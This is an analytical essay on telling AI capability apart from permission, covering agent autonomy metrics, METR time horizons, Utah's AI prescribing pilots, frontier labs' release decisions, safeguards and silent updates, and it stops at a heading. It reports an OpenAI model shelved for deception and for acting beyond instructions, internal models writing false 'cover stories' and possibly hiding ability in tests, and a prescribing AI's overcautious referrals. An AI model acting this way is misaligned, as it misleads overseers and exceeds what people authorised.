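Success rates without intervention nearly separate capability from permission, because they fix human help at zero. But users decide when to intervene, and some interventions are unnecessary. Suppose that in March agents finished 60 of every 100 tasks, 23 of them alone and 37 after a researcher stepped in. If 23 of those 37 interventions were needless and researchers later stopped making them, the rate without intervention would double to 46% with the same agent. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful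 4–8 hour tasks in the six months before its September report had involved at least one intervention, so it is quite possible that some of the help was needless.

A change in the mix of tasks could also raise the rate. EconoTimes gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If those rates stayed the same but monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, with serving code making up the rest, overall success would rise from about 30% to 47%. OpenAI saw a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August.

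The agents probably improved a good deal, since success rose by similar amounts in both bands. To find out how much, OpenAI could give its current agents the tasks from March and let nobody intervene. Outside evaluators already run such tests.

### Forty-two minutes and forty hours

The best-known of these tests comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs AI agents on the same tasks with no human help. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

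METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic compares Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, but warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, which is a guess, it does three and a half hours of human work in those 42 minutes, and most of the apparent gap disappears. The 45-second median turn is not good evidence of an overhang either, since a user with a small request has no reason to let the agent run for hours.

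Growth rates are easier to compare than levels. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. More recently they have doubled about every four months, a pace that would multiply them by 1.7 in three months. Claude Code's longest turns grew about 1.8-fold over a similar period. The similarity could be a coincidence, given everything else that changed, but we would expect it if the most ambitious users were extending their runs roughly as fast as the models improved.

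Horizons have grown a lot since then. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, 2026. According to a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's previous set of tasks could not support a week-long estimate because its estimates became unreliable above 16 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks.

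The growth trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one 40-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

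The same multiple of an AI system's time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time people need rises from 2 minutes to 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

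For the overhang, the most important detail is the 50% success rate. Few people would leave an agent alone for a week's worth of work if it failed half the time. Under METR's basic method, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^k},$$

where $H$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table takes $H$ as 40 hours and assumes, for illustration, that $k = 1$.

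| Success rate the user requires | Longest task the agent can handle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 95% | about 2 hours |
| 99% | about 24 minutes |

The model is equally capable in every row. A user who gives it two-hour tasks leaves 38 hours of autonomy unused by the first standard and almost none by the third. Whether an overhang exists depends on the user's risk tolerance and on how much harm a failure would do. If tests catch a bad result at once, a 50% success rate may be good enough. The bottom row is the least certain, because METR says it would need many more tasks to measure success at 99%.

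METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they have clear instructions and a computer can check success on most of them. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none, including the two strongest, met the standard it expects of an employee.

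An employer is probably right to closely supervise an agent on that sort of work. The case for an overhang is strongest for well-specified programming tasks with good automatic tests, where failures are easy to catch. Such tasks still make up a large share of what people use coding agents for.

### Accepting the finished code

At many companies, a reviewer must approve an agent's code before it goes into the product. This approval is another permission, and the approval rate can look like a measure of code quality.

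*WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of AI-assisted development at WhatsApp. One part of the system repaired problems that automatic code checkers had flagged. It prompted a model for a fix, then ran the checkers, compiled the code and ran a limited set of tests. If anything failed, it tried again, up to five times. Only changes that passed went to an engineer for review.

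Every proposed change had therefore met a similar minimum standard, yet the share that engineers accepted ranged from 9% to 100% across eleven types of problem. For two closely related types, they accepted 58% of changes that added a missing threading label (a note about which part of the program may run a piece of code) but only 13% of those that corrected a wrong one. The model may have been worse at corrections, and reviewers may have been reluctant to overrule a label that a colleague had chosen. These rates are based on only 17 and 8 accepted changes, and acceptance rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

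Reviewers may be stricter with AI-written code than with a colleague's, because they will have to answer for code that nobody on the team wrote, or more lenient, because they are tired of reading so much of it. Mao and colleagues conclude that ownership, adoption and risk management were as decisive for the system's success as its technical ability.

Engineers accepted about 60% of changes with one click and took over and revised the other 40%. In an early project that matched privacy requirements to automatic checks, only 108 of the 290 merged changes (37%) had needed no human edits. The higher overall figure could reflect better software, easier tasks or reviewers who had come to trust the system. To find out, the same engineers could review a mix of old AI changes, new AI changes and human changes, all unlabeled.

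## AI prescribing in Utah: a change of law with staged supervision

A company can decide who must approve an agent's code, but the law determines who may prescribe drugs. State and federal laws in the United States reserve prescribing for licensed medical professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has waived its own rule for a few named AI products. A physician approves every prescription at first, and supervision loosens as cases accumulate.

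### A promise not to enforce

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily relax specific state rules for a company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) does this for Doctronic, a health technology company. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For twelve months, the state's licensing division will take no action over the AI renewing prescriptions without a license, or against the physician whose name appears on them. Patients can still sue, federal law still applies, and the office can end the agreement at any time.

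The federal position is less clear. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives consider their product part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The service therefore depends on Utah's waiver and the FDA's restraint, and could lose either without any change in the software.

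### Doctronic's renewals

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. Its chatbot then asks about the drug's effectiveness, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The AI is allowed to renew nearly 200 common drugs, but not to start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

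The agreement sets three phases. In the first, physicians approve renewals for 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. In the second, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In the third, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a first phase of 250 renewals per drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The office's director can amend the terms in writing, so these accounts may reflect later changes or may be mistaken.

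The service went live in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). About seven months into the program, Fierce Healthcare found it still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. Dating autonomous prescribing from the launch would therefore put it at least that much too early. The program may have stayed in phase one because few patients had signed up or because the state wanted more evidence. The rule Dinsmore describes could also explain the delay, because the drug list has about nine classes and 250 renewals in each would mean more than 2,000 reviews.

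### What the agreement rates measure

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. It was also only indirect evidence for the pilot, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

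The first five months of supervised renewals tested the AI on the right task. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

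A higher figure of 97% also circulated. It comes from giving a second physician the recommendations that the first had not approved, and counting a success if either approved. Because the second physician saw only those cases, the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

The published percentages allow a rough correction. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and the second approved 6 of the other 9. If second physicians were as strict overall as the first, they would have questioned 9 of the 100, including 6 that the first had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85 and agreed with each other in 88, close to the 91 in which the first physician agreed with the AI. This fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

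That result is respectable, but the evidence has large gaps. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and were reviewing a decision the AI had already made, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small. Most importantly, the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the AI and the physician could agree on the wrong decision.

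We can learn little about harm from disagreements. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside red team, which tries to make a system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That may be right, but a lack of serious incidents among honest patients isn't evidence that the safeguards would stop someone who lies to the chatbot to get a drug.

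The referral rate could also fall solely because the system was set to tolerate more risk, much as a robotaxi can be set to ask for help less often. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If tuning removed exactly the referrals that physicians considered overcautious, the AI would recommend renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%. In practice, a looser setting would probably also let through some cases that needed a physician. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

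### Nolla's new prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced a Utah service in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The system serves adults, offers only treatments applied to the skin and excludes severe acne. It chooses only from preapproved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured answers to medical questions.

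A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions daily through the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean sampling begins after 600.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The value of that figure depends on how varied the right answers were. If the same cream were right for 80% of patients, a program that recommended it to everyone would score 80%.

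Nolla Health had already been selling something similar for a year. In September 2025 it advertised an acne app in more than 40 states for $59 a month, with clinicians overseeing treatment. Athletech News reported that this price included the medication, so the two prices are not directly comparable. The software may well have improved since then. But Utah's waiver applies only in Utah, and the same software would still need a clinician to prescribe in a state without a waiver. The waiver is enough to explain why the first AI-issued acne prescriptions came in Utah.

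The change of law doesn't fully explain the timing. Utah presumably would not have granted these waivers for the chatbots of 2020, so progress in AI probably made the permission possible. The law then determined where the service appeared and, within a year or two, when. Further launches may be even weaker evidence of technical progress. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals for healthcare pilots, so the number of AI services treating patients could rise quickly if officials simply work through them.

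### How much a clean record would prove

The staged reviews can provide evidence about the rate of serious errors that was not available at launch. If reviewers have found no serious errors by the end of a stage, the rule of three gives an upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence. The table shows this limit for each stage, assuming that each patient receives one prescription and that reviewers recognize every serious error.

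| Stage | Physician's role | Patients so far | Rate a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, phase one | Approves beforehand | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, phase two | Reviews all afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Nolla, first stage | Approves beforehand | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, second stage | Reviews all afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |

A rate of 0.6% would mean 300 serious errors among 50,000 patients. If reviewers noticed only half of the serious errors, the bound would double to 1.2%.

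Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on the drug. Most mistakes with an acne cream cause irritation or delay better treatment, while a mistake with a blood thinner can kill. Doctronic's average covers drugs with very different risks. If ten of its first 250 patients took a blood thinner, ten renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate of 26% for that drug. Requiring 250 renewals in each drug class would be a much better test.

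Once physicians review only a sample of the AI's decisions, they find errors slowly. Suppose Doctronic's AI makes one serious error in the 1,000 prescriptions it renews each month. A physician who checks 10% of renewals would take ten months on average to find the first error, and one who checks 5% would take twenty. Patients and pharmacists might report an error sooner, but only if they connected the harm to the renewal.

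### Access and missing records

Supporters argue that difficulty getting renewals already harms patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medication as prescribed, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A $4 renewal available at midnight could keep some patients on their medication. For acne, the alternative is an average wait of 36 days to see a dermatologist, according to figures Nolla gave Athletech News.

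Those deaths have many causes, and faster renewals would address only some of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and counts unaffordable medicines as part of that. The office acknowledged in its spring update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

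Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice a condition getting worse.

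The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was reviewing every refill and that the program therefore already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address phase three, which was the critics' main worry.

The office takes the objection more seriously in its memo. It points out that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention because a covering clinician works through a queue of requests. Utah pharmacists may also dispense an emergency refill from their own records without reaching the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full health records would therefore hold the AI to a higher standard than some existing services. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which most of these drugs treat. The critics compare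 the AI with a careful physician, while the state compares it with the hurried renewal that many patients actually get. Both comparisons are fair, but only the comparison with hurried renewals shows whether the pilot makes those patients worse off.

The criticism changed the terms. In May, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, but not refuse those who decline. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring screening questions and regular physician visits for blood thinners. The later slides confirm that one drug was removed from the list. If errors fall after these changes, it will be partly because the system handles a narrower range of cases with more human backup.

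TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted tool without facing the original scrutiny again. Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, until the state asked for changes. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants AI to be licensed under common standards, as physicians are. Utah's stages resemble a medical residency, except that residents have passed standard examinations before they treat anyone.

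### Earning less supervision

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for advancing. Officials have said only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. Without a preset threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether a move to phase two reflects good results or a lower standard. Time limits create some pressure to advance, because the original agreement ran only until October 2026 and allowed one extension of up to a year.

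A convincing case for loosening supervision would start with the number of cases in each drug class, as well as percentages. Independent physicians would review a mix of AI and ordinary renewals with the full health record, without knowing which were which. Testers would add invented patients with hidden dangers, such as a recent bleed, to measure how often the AI and its reviewers miss those dangers. Doctronic plans regular software updates, so it would also need to repeat the tests after any major change.

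The state would then need to follow patients' health. Suppose 1% of people end up in an emergency department within 90 days of an ordinary renewal. A study would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2%. Doctronic's first two phases cover 1,250 patients, so they could miss a doubling even if physicians reviewed every case perfectly. The independent evaluation the state has started could check the agreement rates now, but reliably comparing harm would require several times as many patients.

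## Frontier models: what laboratories have, release and let models do

Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah before its AI could renew a prescription. By contrast, the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly decide for themselves when to release a model and what it may do for customers. Outsiders therefore see only the models these companies release and the behavior they allow.

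An early example is GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. The largest public version of GPT-2 thus grew twelvefold in nine months, although OpenAI had already built the full model by February.

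### A shelved model and its successor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

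Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The improvement and the misbehavior may be related, because a model that seldom stops to ask will finish more tasks alone but also do more things that nobody authorized.

Whether GPT-6.1 was more capable than GPT-6 depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose GPT-6 finishes 700 of 1,000 tasks and oversteps its instructions in 2, while GPT-6.1 finishes 800 and oversteps in 10. A benchmark that scores finished tasks would rank GPT-6.1 higher, but a company that tolerates at most 5 oversteps per 1,000 tasks could release only GPT-6.

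OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company may have trained away the bad behavior found in GPT-6.1, added monitoring that catches it, or accepted more of it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't lower its standard, though a company can tighten its written requirements and still judge a particular model leniently. Scores for both models on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would be much better evidence. Release dates don't help, because they make the two steps OpenAI took between September and November look like one large step.

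### Four delays in one essay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several ways in which the company was holding back. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists four that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | What it delays or limits |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model (the first and largest stage of training) starts at least six weeks late | Future capability |
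| No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Customers' access |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model until further tests | Employees' access |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on capabilities research | One internal use, and so perhaps future capability |

In the press, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the release pause, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) led with the training delay. A release pause widens the gap between internal and public models, because internal work continues. A training delay tends to narrow it, because the internal models improve more slowly while the public ones catch up.

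Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. If so, the company's risk tolerance fell. The release pause, by contrast, happened because the filters were not yet good enough for the models they had to guard. Better filters could end the pause without any change in the models or Anthropic's risk tolerance.

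The pause had little visible effect at first. Anthropic had released its newest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, three weeks before the essay. The company had been releasing models about once a month, so no one could yet have detected a pause from its release dates alone.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to release their newest models at all. They described unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. Some of these people wanted the companies to stop training new models, so they probably weren't trying to promote them. But the article gives no test scores, so it's unclear what "far more powerful" means.

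The mathematical proofs that unreleased models have produced show ability. They can be used to measure the gap in ability between unreleased and public models only if someone gives the public model the same problems, computing budget and human help.

A rough estimate is possible from the growth of time horizons, which METR found to be doubling about every four months. If a laboratory's best model waits $d$ months before release and the public version is equally capable, the internal horizon is about

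$$2^{d/4}$$

times the public one. A two-month wait gives a factor of 1.4, and a six-month wait gives 2.8. An ordinary period of testing could therefore account for a sizable gap, without any secret breakthrough.

Changes in the wait before release also distort the apparent speed of progress. Suppose a laboratory improves its models at a steady pace but lengthens the wait from one month in September to three months in December. The public model in September matches the internal model of August, and the public model in December matches that of September, so the public sees one month of progress in three months. If the wait returns to one month by March, the public then sees five months of progress in the next three, and the laboratory's steady progress would look like a slump followed by a breakthrough.

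Anthropic's case would be less clear-cut, because delaying training should also slow its internal progress. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all.

A model that customers cannot use may still affect people outside the company. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For a safety assessment, the date employees first let a model act on its own may matter more than its release date.

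### Withheld results in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

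The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

Even so, the statement is fairly strong evidence of capability. Two laboratories made such discoveries separately, and both are acting as if the findings matter, having brought forward their own systems' switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the statement lacks the information needed to measure progress, such as when the models became able to do this and how much the researchers helped.

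Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. Someone who counted detailed publications would see two results in July and none in December, and might conclude that progress had stalled.

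The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A public model tested on such attacks in 2027 might therefore score lower than its predecessor despite being better at the mathematics.

### Unable, unwilling or blocked

When a model doesn't do something, it may be unable to, it may refuse, or a filter may block it. In a typical hosted service, a filter first scans the request and may stop it. If the request gets through, the model may decline it because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, another filter may scan the answer before the user sees it. Only a request that passes all these stages tests what the model can do.

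Let $c$ be the share of tasks the model can complete when it tries, $r$ the share it refuses, and $b$ the share of the rest that filters block. If these are independent, the success rate a user observes is

$$s = c(1-r)(1-b).$$

A model that can do 80% of the tasks, refuses half of them and has three quarters of the rest blocked will succeed on 10%. A weaker model that can do only 10% of the tasks and has no safeguards gets the same score. If the developer of the stronger model reduces refusals from 50% to 20%, its score rises to 16%. That looks like a 60% improvement, but the model's capability, $c$, has not changed. In practice the three factors are not independent, since refusals tend to cluster on the most harmful requests.

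To estimate $c$, developers can test a version of the model without its safeguards. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7. The company ran evaluations on the final released version, but for some dangerous capabilities it reported the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

The highest score is sensible for judging risk because it is less likely to understate what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. It is a poor guide to what customers will experience, and alone it does not show how much the safeguards reduce the score. It also tends to be a little too high. If Anthropic tested five equally able versions and each score had a standard error of 4 percentage points, the highest score would on average be nearly 5 points above the versions' true ability.

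Succeeding at a task in a test without safeguards proves that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little computing power, or the model may have hidden its ability. Hiding is a serious possibility for models like GPT-6.1 that deceive people during tests. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes write a "cover story" instead of their real reasoning.

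### A looser rule and a weaker hacker

In March 2025, OpenAI loosened its rules for images in ChatGPT, allowing many pictures of public figures that it had previously refused. It explained that it wanted to move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. The rule change did not make the model more capable, but OpenAI released a much better image generator at the same time, so a user who received a convincing picture of a politician that week was seeing the effects of both changes. An image that the old rules already allowed, such as a restaurant menu with legible text, would have been a cleaner test of the new generator.

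To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. This was a real loss of capability, although it came from a decision about acceptable risk.

Moonshot had good reason to remove hacking knowledge from a model whose weights it later published, because anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Missing knowledge takes more effort to restore, though a determined user could train the model on hacking material again. The removal was only a partial safeguard, since the published model still scored 48 percentage points above the previous model's 33%. Without the removal, the gain would have been 57.5 points. An outsider who knew only the final score would have underestimated what Moonshot's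 training methods could achieve.

### When a laboratory rewrites its rules

Most leading laboratories publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. It lists capability thresholds, the tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and what the laboratory must do if it has. A framework is therefore the closest thing to a public statement of a laboratory's risk tolerance, and a revision may indicate that this tolerance has changed.

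In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of the revision disclosed each change. Developers had published such an account for eight of the twelve pairs.

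| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that the account did not clearly identify | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Material changes that it did not mention even in general terms | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Weakened commitments not clearly identified | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments not clearly identified | 28 of 54 | 52% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them (all twelve pairs) | 230 of 306 | 75% |

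The last row leaves out 173 new commitments, which makes the frameworks look as if they are mostly getting weaker. With those included, just under half of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated something. A simple count can't show whether a new commitment makes up for a lost one.

The coding is also open to question. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the codebook, made the final decisions. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly, but their estimates of the share not clearly identified were within six percentage points of Zhu's. Zhu also warns that silence is not evidence of a motive to conceal.

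A laboratory can change a threshold without clearly announcing it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company later removed the 2x figure and compared progress with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Suppose research already runs at 1.8 times its 2020–2024 pace, and a new model would raise that to 3 times. Under the old wording, the model's developer would be well past the example of a twofold speed-up. If "historical" comes to include recent years, the speed-up is only 1.7-fold, and the developer could argue that it hasn't reached the threshold.

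An outsider can detect a moved threshold by judging a new model's test results under both the old and the new framework. If the model passes only under the new one, the revision made the release possible. If it passes under both, the revision did not affect whether the model could be released, whatever its purpose. This method works only if the developer publishes the results, and it does not detect a developer applying an unchanged rule more leniently.

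Laboratories give reasons for moving their thresholds in both directions. Zhu notes that Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that bound only itself, in a revision where 58 of 86 material changes were not clearly identified. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could widen permissions after a competitor's release even if its own model and test results stayed the same.

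The argument for tighter restrictions is that the models have become more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI is surpassing people in one field after another and that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks. But Amodei also calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Competition therefore limits how much even a cautious laboratory is willing to slow down.

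### When a model changes under the same name

A laboratory can also change what a model does without revising its framework or announcing a new model. It can edit the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), adjust a filter or route some requests to a different model. None of these requires new weights. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects users and the company does not disclose it.

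One paper scored nine model developers and seven hosting companies on whether someone could detect a silent update, using 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. It did not count the updates themselves, which outsiders mostly can't see. The developers averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so small differences between companies mean little.

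| Practice | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |

The last two rows matter most for separating capability from permission. A laboratory could publish a careful evaluation in March and loosen a filter in June, and nobody outside the laboratory could show that the March results no longer described the service. A stable name also gives little assurance that the model is the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

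An outsider can still look for sudden changes in behavior, for example by sending a service the same 400 borderline requests every week, along with harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If refusals drop from 30% to 20% and performance on the harmless tasks stays the same, the company has probably loosened a rule. With 400 requests, the drop is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50, it would be only slightly larger than its standard error. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so an independent tester may need permission to run this check.

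Sometimes the same model is available with different safeguards. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not apply those filters. Sending the same requests to both would give only a rough estimate of what Microsoft's filters block, because neither company lets outsiders verify that the two services run the same version.

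## AI mathematics: progress that needs little permission

Mathematics has hardly any of the gatekeepers that complicate the other cases. No regulator licenses proofs, and a wrong proof injures nobody. Cryptography is a partial exception, and Anthropic and OpenAI withheld findings in that field in December. The nearest thing to a regulator is an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped assemble. The group asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and OpenAI declined, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

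Failed attempts at a proof also do little harm, because users can discard them. An AI model that fails on nine open problems out of ten can still be an extraordinary mathematician, while a robotaxi with that failure rate would be useless. In the launch-date model, the tolerance $\tau$ for mathematics is therefore close to 100%, provided that someone can tell the good proofs from the bad, and computers now do much of that checking.

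One correct proof of an open problem is therefore enough to show that an AI system can produce such a proof, whereas showing that a robotaxi rarely crashes takes millions of miles of driving. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" in this sense. Measuring how often the system succeeds also requires a count of its attempts.

### What a Lean proof certifies

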